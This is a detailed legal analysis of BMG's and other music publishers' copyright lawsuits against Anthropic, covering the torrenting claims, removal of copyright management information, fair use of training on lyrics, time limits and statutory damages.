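The publishers cite Mann's sworn testimony to support their allegation that Amodei and others approved the LibGen download. If the testimony supports this, it is much better evidence of Amodei's role than his remark about a "slog". BMG's claim concerns the same downloads, so BMG could also use the testimony, chiefly to argue that any infringement was wilful. The allegation that Amodei personally authorised the torrenting, which Music Business Worldwide attributed to BMG, appears in the publishers' complaint.

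Other parts of the complaint are less reliable. The publishers say Amodei admitted that Anthropic had "many places from which" it could have bought books, but they cite Alsup's fair-use order, where the words are Alsup's. They suppose that Anthropic also torrented films and music only because it used BitTorrent heavily. They also say that each pirated work was probably shared thousands of times, but like BMG, they infer the uploading from how BitTorrent works and cite no record of it.

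### What Lee dismissed in November 2026

After the publishers had amended the complaint a second time, Anthropic and Amodei each asked Lee to dismiss parts of it. PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) and Music Business Worldwide describe the two motions, both filed on August 3. They attacked three claims:

- **The claim over Claude's answers.** Anthropic said the publishers had not given one example of an answer that reproduced any of the listed songs.
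- **The CMI claim.** Anthropic said the law forbids removing identifying details only from a complete work, which here means the whole composition, and that the publishers never alleged it had one. This sits oddly beside the torrenting claim, since a songbook normally prints the music along with the words. But the CMI claim is about what Anthropic removed during training, and Anthropic denies training its commercial models on the torrented books.
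- **The direct torrenting claim against Amodei.** His lawyers said the publishers had alleged "zero facts" to show that he copied anything himself. The publishers answered that a chief executive is directly liable for copying that he authorises or directs.

Lee dismissed claims against both Anthropic and Amodei on November 4 but let the publishers amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The dismissed claims were almost certainly the three above, rather than the whole suit as the headline suggests, because judges normally dismiss only what a defendant has asked them to. Neither motion challenged the torrenting claims against Anthropic and Mann or the claim over training. Amodei also did not challenge a separate claim that he contributed to other people's infringement.

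Anthropic had asked Lee to permanently dismiss the claim over Claude's answers, but Lee permitted an amendment. No new complaint has been reported yet.

The torrenting claim against Anthropic should therefore still be pending, which is mildly encouraging for BMG. Anthropic may have chosen not to seek dismissal because the downloads are so well documented that a motion would have been hopeless. It still contests the claim and can later argue fair use or point to gaps in the evidence.

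The CMI claim may be harder to revive. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of similar claims about an AI coding model in *Doe v. GitHub*. Anthropic told Judge Lee about the decision the next day in the first Concord case, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The ruling also threatens BMG's CMI claim, but it does not concern piracy.

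### Round Hill, Sony and Warner Chappell

Round Hill Music, an independent publisher and record label, sued Anthropic on August 17, 2026. It attached a list of 500 songs as a sample of its catalogue, according to PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music sues Anthropic* (2026). Citing the authors' case, Round Hill alleges that "hundreds or more" of the torrented books contain its songs, and that keeping the books in an internal repository is a separate infringement. It also alleges that Anthropic scraped lyrics from the web and used data derived from YouTube.

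Round Hill says its damages could approach or exceed $1 billion. The 500 songs on its list would bring in at most $75 million at $150,000 each, so it must be counting many unlisted songs or several awards for each song.

Sony and Warner Chappell sued later that month. They accuse Anthropic of scraping websites, exploiting datasets and "destructively scanning" printed music, according to Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*. That list doesn't include torrenting, so their suit may not help BMG much with its piracy claim unless the datasets include pirated books. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the suit was "the third lawsuit from the same lawyers" and recycled old allegations. Those lawyers, Oppenheim + Zebrak, also represent the Concord publishers.

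BMG has different lawyers, but its suit covers some of the same songs as the other publishers' suits. "Uptown Funk" is in both BMG's complaint and the one by Sony and Warner Chappell. Lee noted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026) that BMG's songs also overlap with those in the Concord cases. Anthropic had suggested that the publishers might dispute who owned what. If several companies own shares of a song, they might also have to settle who can recover damages for it.

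In that order, dated April 24, Lee paused the two Concord cases and BMG's for about 90 days so the parties could coordinate. She also asked whether the second Concord case could begin with a few representative songs. If she took that approach in BMG's case, the evidence for the songs considered first would matter far more than the length of BMG's lists.

### How to prove that a song was in a pirated file

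To win a torrenting claim, a publisher has to connect each song with a file that Anthropic downloaded. With the LibGen and PiLiMi catalogues and the files themselves, it could do this in four steps:

1. Search the catalogues for songbooks by title, author or ISBN.
2. Check that Anthropic took the file, since it skipped most of the books in the PiLiMi catalogue.
3. Check that the edition contains the song. An anthology such as *The Best Songs Ever* has appeared in several editions with different contents, so the publisher needs the right ISBN.
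4. Open the file and find the song. In a PDF, the publisher can look at the page. A search of the extracted text may miss a lyric split into syllables, so it is safer to search for the title as well.

The extracted text may also reveal lyrics in books other than songbooks, such as a biography that quotes a chorus. A publisher could sue over those copies too, but Anthropic would have copied only a few lines, and the biographer may have quoted them lawfully.

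The Concord publishers have publicly taken the first step. They say the catalogues list many hundreds of books that contain their songs, and they name six, including *The Best Songs Ever*, with "Every Breath You Take", and the *Harry Styles Songbook*, with "Sign of the Times". Since September 2025 they should also have been able to check the text of the files. Their complaint relies on the catalogues, perhaps because, as they point out, the catalogues are not confidential.

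| Plaintiff | Songs listed | Link between songs and pirated files |
|---|---|---|
| Concord publishers, second case | 714 for torrenting | LibGen and PiLiMi catalogues, with six songbooks named |
| BMG, original complaint | 493 in all; number for torrenting unknown | Two songbooks named in Books3; three songs allegedly torrented, with no book named |
| Round Hill | 500 in all, as a sample | Facts from the authors' case, and an allegation that "hundreds or more" of the books contain its songs |

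BMG's case for linking its lyrics to LibGen and PiLiMi is clearly weaker than the Concord publishers'. BMG relied on court rulings and journalism, although it could have searched the libraries' catalogues like anyone else. Its allegations about Books3 are more specific, but they cover only two songs.

BMG can probably fix this easily. One of the six books that the Concord publishers name is a guitar edition of *Let It Bleed*, the Rolling Stones album that includes "You Can't Always Get What You Want". BMG connects that song only with Books3. If the guitar edition covers the whole album, as such books usually do, Anthropic may have torrented the song as well. BMG can also ask for the text and metadata that van Keulen ordered Anthropic to give the other publishers. Anthropic would find it hard to argue that this is too burdensome, since it has already produced the same material.

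BMG's torrenting list may still turn out to be short. The Concord publishers had the catalogues, and presumably Anthropic's own files, but their list of songs for the torrenting claim was only about 3.5% as long as their list for the training claim. Both lists are only examples, so the percentage doesn't measure how many songs were in pirated books, but it suggests that publishers find it much easier to accuse Anthropic of training on a song than to find the song in a torrented file.

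The Concord publishers also framed their torrenting claim to hold even if Anthropic trained no commercial Claude model on these books, as it says. They argue that Anthropic infringed by downloading the books, whatever it did with them afterwards. BMG makes the same argument, but part of its torrenting claim depends on later training.

### The fight over training on lyrics

In the first Concord case, the publishers and Anthropic have both asked Lee for summary judgment on whether training Claude on lyrics was fair use. She heard their arguments on October 21, 2026, and no ruling has been reported since.

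The publishers' best argument concerns Claude's output. They say that Anthropic trained Claude to answer requests for lyrics, and that Claude responds with exact copies, distorted versions and new lyrics that can replace human ones, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Neither Alsup nor Chhabria had evidence of substantial copying in a model's answers, so the publishers can accept both rulings and still argue that their case is different. They also quote Amodei saying that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content", and say that Anthropic had no guardrails to stop Claude from reciting lyrics until after they sued. Anthropic says it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them.

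Anthropic's best answer is that the publishers have merged two uses, training and answering, that the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision requires courts to judge separately. It says it needed essentially all the public text on the web to build a general-purpose model, and that lyrics were a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of words it collected, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). Lyrics are already free to read online, and Claude's guardrails exist to prevent it from reciting them, so recitation can hardly be the purpose of the training.

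This convincingly explains why Anthropic built Claude, but not fully why it needed lyrics. If they were such a small part of the data, leaving them out might have made little difference to Claude. The publishers point out that Claude's use for coding or drug research has nothing to do with lyrics, and argue that under *Warhol* Anthropic must justify copying them. Anthropic could reply that almost any single category of text is dispensable, and that a developer who had to justify each one separately could never train a general model. Lee's decision may depend on whether she asks why Anthropic needed these songs or why it needed so much text.

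The two sides also disagree about harm to the market. The publishers say that AI-generated songs are crowding streaming services and charts, and that a court should consider what would happen if the practice became widespread. Anthropic responds that Universal told investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". It also cites expert analysis that Claude has not reduced interest in online lyrics.

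Universal's statement is awkward for the publishers, although it describes the present and the law also counts likely future harm. The publishers also have a problem with causation, because people can make songs with specialised music generators or write lyrics with other companies' models. A large number of AI songs therefore does not by itself show that Claude did much damage.

The publishers have more evidence of licensing than the authors did. Universal has already licensed some of its songs to the music companies Udio and KLAY for AI training. Anthropic says the publishers cannot claim a market in training licences, and Chhabria's reason for ignoring lost licence fees would apply even to an active market.

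Lee seemed receptive to Anthropic's defence of training at the first October hearing and frustrated with its arguments at the second, so the outcome is hard to predict from her remarks. According to Law360, she also suggested at the first hearing that AI-written "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. She may treat exact copies, altered lyrics and new songs differently.

The parties also disagree about who is responsible for infringing answers. Anthropic says the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer and that the publishers' agents prompted many of the examples. The publishers reply that the guardrails show Anthropic controls what Claude produces. This dispute matters for BMG's claim over Claude's answers but matters little to its piracy claim.

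### What a ruling would mean for BMG

BMG is not a party to the first Concord case, so a ruling for Anthropic there would not bind it. But Judge Lee would be unlikely to reach a different result on similar facts, so BMG's claim that Anthropic scraped its lyrics and trained on them would probably fail unless BMG had better evidence of market harm. BMG could still sue over lyrics in Claude's answers if Lee's ruling covered only training.

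A ruling that training on lyrics is fair use would weaken the torrenting claim only if Judge Lee also assessed the downloads by their ultimate purpose, as Judge Chhabria did and Judge Alsup did not.

Anthropic's arguments would make it harder to extend such a ruling to torrenting. In 2025 it kept torrenting claims out of the first Concord case by saying they would transform the case. In the authors' case, it wanted Alsup to treat downloading and training as one use, but it now relies on *Warhol* to separate training from Claude's answers. If Lee accepts that separation, BMG can ask her to separate downloading from training too.

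Lee has given some sign that she sees torrenting as a distinct issue. In April 2026 she refused Anthropic's request to pause the second Concord case indefinitely. She wrote that it raised claims and theories that were not in the first case, and that discovery on them "should proceed regardless of potential developments" there.

Lee could also find that the important facts are in dispute and leave fair use for a trial, in which case BMG would learn little.

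A ruling against Anthropic would help BMG more than a ruling for Anthropic would hurt it. Courts sometimes stop a defendant from rearguing an issue it has already lost, even against a new plaintiff, though usually only after a final judgment. Anthropic would answer that fair use depends partly on the market for each work, and that BMG's songs are different. Even so, BMG would have a strong claim over any song Anthropic scraped from the web and used for training. Anthropic would also lose its best defence to torrenting, since even Chhabria's approach excuses a download only if the training was fair. But BMG would then need the torrenting claim less, because it could recover for many of the same songs without finding them in a pirated book.

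## Anthropic's answer to BMG, and whether the claim came too late

On October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked Judge Lee to dismiss the CMI claim in BMG's amended complaint and the claim over lyrics in the answers of newer Claude models. PayAuthors reports that the motion does not seek dismissal of the claims over copying for training, and its summary does not mention any challenge to the torrenting allegations. Lee will hear the motion on February 24, 2027. No report of BMG's response has appeared yet.

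### What BMG seems to have dropped

The CMI claim has moved from fifth to third, most likely because BMG dropped its two claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by Claude's users. BMG may have merged some claims instead, but other publishers were giving up the same two that spring. Concord Music Group (2026) and its co-plaintiffs told Anthropic on April 19 that they would not pursue theirs in the first Concord case, and offered to dismiss them permanently.

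AI Musicpreneur, a site about AI and the music business, attributes such retreats to the Supreme Court's unanimous decision in favour of Cox Communications, an internet provider. Music companies had sued Cox for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating songs. About a week after BMG sued Anthropic, the Court ruled that supplying a service to known infringers does not by itself make the supplier liable. Claude has many lawful uses, and Anthropic tries to stop it from reciting lyrics, so BMG would have struggled to show that Anthropic intended its users to infringe.

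Dropping these claims would not weaken the piracy claim, which concerns what Anthropic did itself.

### Lyrics from newer models

BMG gives six examples of Claude reproducing its lyrics. Anthropic says all six come from a 2023 declaration by an investigator in the first Concord case, so they are not evidence about models released after that case began in October 2023. It adds that BMG itself describes the later models as having stronger guardrails. Anthropic wants this part of the claim dismissed "with prejudice", which would stop BMG from bringing it again with new examples.

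Anthropic is right that an answer from 2023 is poor evidence of what a 2026 model does. Its request for a permanent dismissal is harder to justify, because BMG could test the current models and add the results to its complaint. Lee almost certainly accepted a similar argument in the second Concord case in November, but Law360 reported that she let those publishers amend their complaint.

If Anthropic wins this point, BMG can still sue over the early models, but the loss could affect its piracy claim. Under Judge Chhabria's approach, BMG has to show that training harmed the market for its songs, and its most direct evidence of harm is that the models recited lyrics. That evidence would be weaker if it came only from models that Anthropic has since retired.

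### What Anthropic has not conceded

A defendant does not admit a claim by leaving it out of a motion to dismiss. Under the federal rules, Anthropic can still argue later that the torrenting claim is legally inadequate, and it can contest the evidence at summary judgment or trial. A defendant loses only a few objections by omitting them from its first motion, such as that it should not have to defend itself in that court.

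Anthropic still has to file an answer, the document in which a defendant admits or denies each allegation and lists its defences. A partial motion to dismiss usually postpones the answer until the judge has ruled, so Anthropic may not file one before spring 2027. Fair use and the time limit both belong in the answer. If Anthropic left out the time limit, it could lose that defence, although judges often let defendants correct such an omission early in a case.

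The torrenting claim should therefore go ahead whatever Lee decides in February. PayAuthors noted that Anthropic also left torrenting out of its August motion in the second Concord case. A challenge would probably have failed, because Lee had already allowed the adult-film owners' torrenting suit against Meta to proceed.

### The claim over removed credits

US law forbids intentionally removing CMI without permission, or distributing copies of a work knowing that someone has removed it. In both cases, a violation also requires that the person know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that this will induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement. Lawyers call these two requirements about the defendant's knowledge or intent "double scienter".

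BMG Rights Management says that Anthropic tested three programs for extracting text from web pages: Readability, Newspaper and jusText. Anthropic allegedly found that jusText left in too much "useless junk", and preferred Newspaper because it removed more, including copyright notices and owners' names. BMG also alleges that Anthropic knew a model trained on the stripped text would reproduce lyrics without their credits.

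BMG's account of the tools is specific enough to be plausible, but there is an innocent explanation for removing copyright notices. They often sit in page footers, which developers remove along with menus and other clutter. In a similar case, *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers sued a company whose software had stripped identifying data from their pictures of houses. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them because they had no evidence that the company knew, or had reason to know, that the missing data would lead to infringement. BMG therefore needs to show more than that Newspaper deleted the notices.

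Lee dismissed the CMI claims in the first Concord case in March 2025 because the publishers had not specifically alleged intentional removal, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee rejects Anthropic's motion to dismiss parts of Concord Music's complaint* (2025) reports that she let an amended version proceed that October. BMG could reasonably have expected its own CMI claim to survive when it sued five months after that ruling.

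The Ninth Circuit then affirmed the dismissal of the CMI claims in *Doe v. GitHub* on September 16, 2026. Programmers had sued over Copilot, an AI coding assistant trained on public code, because it produced code without the original authors' notices. According to PayAuthors' account of Anthropic's motion, the court treated a language model's outputs as new works, from which nobody had removed any CMI.

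This reasoning is a serious problem for the part of BMG's claim about Claude's answers. Under it, writing out a lyric without naming the songwriter creates a copy that never had a credit, which is different from removing a credit from an existing copy. *Doe v. GitHub* binds Lee, so BMG would have to persuade her that the ruling does not cover exact copies. BMG can argue that a word-for-word lyric is hardly a new work.

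*Doe v. GitHub* less clearly defeats the allegation about training data, because a program that extracts the text of a lyric page and discards the footer starts with an original page that has a credit on it. Anthropic separately argues that BMG has not plausibly alleged that the tools removed CMI from BMG's songs in particular, or that Anthropic had the required knowledge.

The claim fits scraped lyrics much better than pirated books. According to PayAuthors, BMG alleges that Anthropic also removed CMI from "torrented works", but all three named programs are designed for web pages. Anthropic would have needed other software to extract text from a PDF songbook. Books3 was already plain text when Anthropic downloaded it, so any credits missing from the two songbooks in that file may have disappeared earlier, when somebody else converted them. The e-books that Anthropic torrented presumably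 still had their copyright pages, and so did any pieces it uploaded.

BMG also has to connect the removal with an infringement. Stripping credits from a songbook after downloading it cannot have helped Anthropic download it, though it might have helped conceal the copying. A ruling that training was fair use could defeat the CMI claim too. Chhabria rejected the authors' CMI claim against Meta in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* because he had already held that Meta's copying was fair use, which left no infringement to assist or conceal.

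If BMG loses the CMI claim, it loses a separate source of damages, but it can still sue over the downloads.

### When the three years begin

The time limit could damage the piracy claim much more than anything in the October motion. A copyright owner must sue within three years after a claim "accrued", a word the Copyright Act doesn't define. The three years could start on the date of the infringement (the injury rule) or when the owner learned of it or reasonably should have (the discovery rule). Under the discovery rule, an owner with good reason to be suspicious has to investigate and cannot extend the deadline by ignoring the signs.

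The Ninth Circuit follows the discovery rule, so Lee must too, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule is correct. In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), a music producer, Sherman Nealy, sued in 2018 over uses of his songs that went back to 2008. He said he had learned of them only after leaving prison. Warner Chappell, which is now itself suing Anthropic, argued that he could recover money only for the three years before he sued. The Court held, six to three, that an owner who sues in time can recover damages for the whole period. But the majority only assumed that the discovery rule applied, since neither side had asked it to decide that question. The three dissenters thought the Copyright Act almost certainly does not allow such a rule in ordinary cases.

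Each infringing act also has its own deadline, as the Supreme Court explained in *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014). An owner who is too late to sue over one copy can still sue over a copy the defendant made later. Keeping the old copy does not restart the three-year period.

Under *American Pipe v. Utah* (1974) and a 1983 decision that extended it, filing a class action pauses the time limit for suing for everyone in the proposed class. The time starts running again for people who leave the class or whom the judge excludes, and they can then bring their own suits within whatever time they had left. The pause keeps people from having to file thousands of separate suits just to protect their claims, but it cannot revive a claim that had already expired.

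### Anthropic's argument against the opt-out authors

Anthropic has used the time limit against authors who left the $1.5 billion settlement to sue on their own. The journalist John Carreyrou and several others sued Anthropic and seven other AI companies in December 2025. Anthropic moved to dismiss, pointing out that in their own complaint the authors had dated Anthropic's disclosure of Books3 to a paper published on December 9, 2021, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic moves to dismiss John Carreyrou's lawsuit filed by 5 authors* (2026). By Anthropic's account, they had until December 2024 to sue. Anthropic also said that Carreyrou had not alleged that his books were in Books3.

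The 2021 paper, by Askell and colleagues, is weak support for this argument because it never names Books3. An author would have had to find an AI research paper, follow its citation to another paper, and guess that Anthropic had used one particular component. The Carreyrou authors may have helped Anthropic by describing the paper as a disclosure.

That case was still going in October 2026, when the two sides chose private mediation, to be held by June 14, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026). The court requires parties to choose a process like this, so their choice does not mean they are close to settling.

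A larger group of opt-out authors sued on June 17, 2026, over nearly 500 works, according to EIN Presswire's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic* (2026). They also named Dario Amodei and Ben Mann as defendants. By October the case had 102 authors and 875 works. PayAuthors' *Anthropic's reply* (2026), which covers Anthropic's last brief before the hearing, includes the arguments over timing.

According to Anthropic, the authors do not dispute that their claims are late if the three-year time limit began with the downloads. They rely on the discovery rule and on the limit being paused during the authors' class action. Anthropic responds that one sentence about the discovery rule is not enough for 875 works. It also says that the class action could not pause the limit for claims about distribution or the central library, because the complaint in that case did not make them.

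Anthropic has the better argument on distribution, because the authors in the class action sued only over the right to reproduce their books. Its argument about the library is weaker, because Judge Alsup rejected much the same objection in 2025. Anthropic is now making it to a different judge, P. Casey Pitts.

Even if the pause applied, some claims would still be too late. The class action began on August 19, 2024, more than three years after the Books3 and LibGen downloads, so those claims had already expired if the time limit ran from the downloads. Only the claims over the July 2022 PiLiMi downloads had time left, about 11 months. The opt-out authors therefore need the discovery rule for the LibGen books, which are most of what Anthropic torrented.

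Pitts has not ruled on the motion. He will hear it on December 17, 2026, together with Anthropic's request to pause discovery about uploading, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Pitts sets the schedule in the opt-out authors' BitTorrent suit* (2026). Under his schedule, fact discovery ends in June 2027, and he will not set a trial date before March 2028.

Anthropic's brief also indicates how it may fight BMG over uploading. Anthropic argues that the authors identify no particular work it uploaded, no recipient and no complete transfer. BMG's original complaint has the same gaps. Anthropic also argues that any uploading happened automatically, at other users' request, and involved at most pieces of files. The point about automatic uploading is less persuasive, because somebody at Anthropic chose to run the program and could presumably have changed its settings.

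### BMG's dates

BMG sued on March 17, 2026, so anything Anthropic copied after March 17, 2023, is within the three-year limit even under the injury rule. That includes the training of later Claude models and the scanning of printed books, which began after Anthropic hired Tom Turvey in 2024. All the downloads from pirated collections happened before March 17, 2023, so the piracy claim depends on the discovery rule much more than the rest of BMG's case does.

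| Collection | Anthropic's download | Deadline counted from the download | When BMG could plausibly have known | Deadline counted from then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | January or February 2021 | Early 2024 | July 2024, when Proof News linked Anthropic to The Pile | July 2027 |
| LibGen | June 2021 | June 2024 | June 2025, when Alsup described the download | June 2028 |
| PiLiMi | July 2022 | July 2025 | June 2025, for the same reason | June 2028 |

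The dates in the fourth column are debatable, but they would have to be much earlier for BMG's claim to be late. The claim is in time unless BMG knew, or should have known, about the infringement before March 17, 2023. Nothing public had connected Anthropic with LibGen or PiLiMi by then. BMG said in its original complaint that another lawsuit "revealed" the torrenting in 2025. Bloomberg Law reported that the Concord publishers also said they learned of it from Alsup's class order that July. BMG should still say when it found out, since Anthropic has criticised the opt-out authors for giving so little detail.

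Anthropic has a somewhat better argument about Books3. BMG also cites the December 2021 paper, though only as an admission that Anthropic used Common Crawl. It says Anthropic should have realised that The Pile and Common Crawl contained BMG's lyrics, because the contents of both are "publicly known". Anthropic could reply that BMG should have realised this as well. But BMG could not sue Anthropic just because its songs were in a public dataset. It also needed reason to think that Anthropic had copied them, and the paper gave a music publisher very little reason to think so. *The Atlantic* did not publish its investigation of Books3 until August 2023.

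If the 2021 paper really was an admission about Common Crawl, BMG may be too late to sue over the research models the paper describes. BMG would lose little, because Anthropic trained its commercial models later and each new copy has its own deadline for suing.

Anthropic might also cite Lee's criticism of the Concord publishers' diligence, which Miller reported. Those publishers had been suing Anthropic for two years and could demand its documents, while BMG could not because it was not in any lawsuit with Anthropic. Lee was also applying a different rule, which governs late changes to an existing complaint.

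The pause during the class action is unlikely to help BMG, because it benefits only members of the proposed class, who owned rights in books. BMG might qualify if it owned rights in a songbook, and the pause would then make a claim over a PiLiMi copy timely even without the discovery rule. But if that songbook is on the settlement list, BMG may have given up the claim by not opting out. BMG would be safer relying on the discovery rule than arguing that it belonged to the class.

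Anthropic does not appear to have argued that BMG sued too late. PayAuthors mentions no such argument in its summary of the October motion. Anthropic can still make the argument in its answer, and probably will, because it has done so against two groups of opt-out authors. If Anthropic does, Lee may need evidence of what BMG knew and when, which would make an early dismissal less likely.

Under current law, BMG's claims over the downloads are probably in time. The greater risk for BMG is that the Supreme Court takes up the question it left open in *Nealy* and rejects the discovery rule before the case is over. BMG would then be too late to sue over any of the three downloads, or over any uploading at the same time. It could still sue over copies that Anthropic made from the pirated files after March 17, 2023, but it would have to find them in Anthropic's internal records. There may be few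 such copies if, as Anthropic says, it used no LibGen or PiLiMi books in its commercial models.

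## What damages on 493 works could amount to

If BMG proves infringement, it can claim statutory damages without showing that it lost any money. Under section 504(c) of the U.S. Copyright Act, the usual award is between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work. If the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, the maximum rises to $150,000 per work. If the defendant proves that it had no reason to think it was infringing, the award can be as low as $200 per work.

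Wilfulness raises the maximum but not the minimum. A jury could decide that Anthropic knowingly pirated a songbook and still award $750 for a song in it.

BMG also wants damages for the removal of CMI. The U.S. Code's *Civil remedies* section for such claims allows $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. The table assumes that the 493 works are all different songs, that BMG wins on every one, and that Anthropic committed one CMI violation per song.

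| Basis | Per song | 493 songs |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent infringement, minimum | $200 | $98,600 |
| Ordinary infringement, minimum | $750 | $369,750 |
| Ordinary infringement, maximum | $30,000 | $14.79 million |
| Wilful infringement, maximum | $150,000 | $73.95 million |
| CMI removal, minimum | $2,500 | $1.23 million |
| CMI removal, maximum | $25,000 | $12.33 million |

The two maximums add up to about $86.3 million. To get that much, BMG would have to win both kinds of claim and prove wilfulness for every song, and persuade the jury to award the maximum each time.

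The CMI figures are the least certain because Congress set those damages per violation, not per work. If Anthropic stripped the credits from one lyric while preparing several datasets, BMG could argue that it committed several violations. BMG would need 40,000 violations, or about 81 per song, to reach $1 billion this way. It might try to count each of Claude's answers that omitted a credit, but *Doe v. GitHub* makes that difficult to argue.

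### Where the talk of billions comes from

Even at $150,000 each, BMG's statutory damages on 493 works would total about $74 million. AI Law Wiki's *BMG Sues Anthropic Copyright Lyrics 2026* (2026) is wrong to say they could total "billions for 493 works".

The mistake probably comes from the other publishers' suits, which cover far more songs. The Concord publishers' figure of more than $3 billion depends on their list of 20,517 songs. *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (Hong, 2026) reports that damages in Sony and Warner Chappell's suit could also reach billions of dollars, because it covers thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of songs.

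BMG could reach that total too if it added enough songs. It calls its two lists "non-exhaustive", and 6,667 songs would be about one in 600 of the nearly four million it says it controls. But BMG would have to show that it owns rights in each added song, that the song is registered and that Anthropic copied it. It would also need to act promptly. Judge Lee refused to let the Concord publishers add torrenting claims to their first case because she thought they had not been diligent, and she might do the same if BMG tried to expand its lists late.

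Until BMG adds songs, the list supports a claim for tens of millions of dollars at most.

### One award per song

BMG asks for up to $150,000 per work "as part of each distinct infringing activity". It describes at least four such activities: training, Claude's answers, torrenting and the central library. If BMG could collect the maximum four times for every song, its damages would come to $295.8 million.

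The law almost certainly does not allow this. Section 504(c) provides one award "for all infringements involved in the action, with respect to any one work". According to the House of Representatives report printed with that section in the U.S. Code, one infringer of one work owes a single amount, however many times it infringed and whether or not the acts were related. If Anthropic scraped "Grenade" from a website, torrented a songbook containing it and recited it to users, BMG would still get one award for "Grenade".

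There is an exception when different infringers are separately liable. Judge Pregerson (2001) applied it in *Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc. v. Krypton Broadcasting of Birmingham, Inc.* to C. Elvin Feltner, whose television stations kept showing Columbia's programmes after losing their licences. Two of the stations aired the same series, *Who's the Boss?* Feltner was jointly liable with each station, but the stations were not jointly liable with each other, so the Ninth Circuit allowed two awards for the same episode.

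BMG might have tried something similar with Claude's users, by treating each person who obtained a lyric as a separate infringer and Anthropic as jointly liable with each of them. But it appears to have dropped its claims about users' infringement. Even with those claims, *Friedman v. Live Nation* (2016) would have been an obstacle. In that case, the Ninth Circuit refused a photographer separate awards for the shops that had sold the defendant's infringing merchandise, because he had not sued the shops. BMG has likewise sued only Anthropic.

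The one-award rule applies to "the action", which leaves open whether an owner could collect a second award for the same work by filing a second suit. The Concord publishers, who have two suits, may test this, while BMG put all its claims in one suit.

CMI damages are a better basis for a second payment, since they come from a different section of the law and compensate for a different wrong. Some judges might still object to awarding damages twice for what they see as one injury.

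Under this rule, if BMG wins on training for a particular song, proving that Anthropic also torrented it would not earn BMG a second award. It could still increase the single award, because evidence of piracy may persuade a jury that Anthropic acted wilfully. The torrenting claim is worth most if Lee holds that training on lyrics is fair use, since BMG would then need another basis for damages.

### Whether a songbook counts as one work

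For statutory damages, all the parts of a compilation count as one work. A compilation is a collection whose creator selected or arranged the contents with some originality, and many songbooks would qualify. If the rule applied to them, Anthropic would owe one award for each pirated songbook, however many of BMG's songs it contained.

The rule exists to keep damages from growing out of proportion. ARL (2008), an association of research libraries, defended it with the example of a magazine containing 100 photographs. Someone who copies the magazine owes at most $150,000 under the rule. If each photograph counted separately, the maximum would be $15 million.

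Courts in the Ninth Circuit ask whether each item has independent economic value, or can "live its own copyright life". The Eleventh Circuit used the same test in another case against Feltner and counted each episode as a work, even though he argued that stations buy whole series and nobody would buy a single episode. Songs meet the test more easily than episodes because people buy, stream and license them one at a time.

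The most useful precedent for BMG is *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2023). VHT, a property photography company, kept its pictures in a database that it had registered as a compilation, and Zillow displayed 2,700 of them on a home-design site without permission. Judge McKeown held for the Ninth Circuit that VHT could recover damages for each photograph. VHT licensed the pictures individually or by property, and Zillow had chosen them for what they showed, without copying the database's arrangement. McKeown added that a photograph's independent value is only one consideration, and that the statutory definition of a compilation decides the question.

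BMG can make much the same argument about its songs. It licenses them separately, says it registered them, and is suing over the songs, not over anyone's selection of them for a book. A print publisher would often own the copyright in that selection.

Unlike Zillow, Anthropic can argue that it copied the selection and arrangement of the songs along with their contents, because it downloaded whole books rather than particular songs. It could also cite *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), in which the Second Circuit in New York allowed only one award per music album because the owners had issued the songs as albums. That reasoning would fit a songbook such as the one for Justin Bieber's *Believe*. But the Second Circuit declined to use the economic-value test that Lee has to apply, so BMG should usually be able to count its songs one by one.

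This would matter a lot if, to take an invented example, all 493 songs came from 60 pirated songbooks and BMG won only on the downloads. The last row of the table uses a different invented case, in which BMG's torrenting list has only 40 songs and each counts as a work.

| Invented case | Awards | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 493 songs in 60 books, counted by song | 493 | $369,750 | $14.79 million | $73.95 million |
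| 493 songs in 60 books, counted by book | 60 | $45,000 | $1.8 million | $9 million |
| 40 torrented songs, counted by song | 40 | $30,000 | $1.2 million | $6 million |

Counting by book would cut the total by 88%. The method would matter much less if BMG also won on lyrics that Anthropic scraped from the web, because a lyric page normally contains one song and isn't part of a songbook.

The number of songs on BMG's torrenting list is unknown, and it may matter more than the compilation rule. If the list has 40 songs, a win on torrenting alone would bring BMG at most $6 million, however a judge reads that rule.

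### Registration and shared songs

Under section 412 of the Copyright Act, the owner of a published work cannot recover statutory damages or legal fees if the infringement began before the work was registered, unless the owner registered it within three months of publication. The owner can still get an injunction, actual damages and the infringer's profits.

BMG says all its listed songs are registered, but the main text of its complaint does not give the registration dates. These are unlikely to matter for "What a Wonderful World", which came out in 1967, but they could matter for a recent song. If a song came out in January 2021 and BMG registered it a year later, BMG could not get statutory damages for Anthropic's LibGen download in June 2021, because the download came before the registration.

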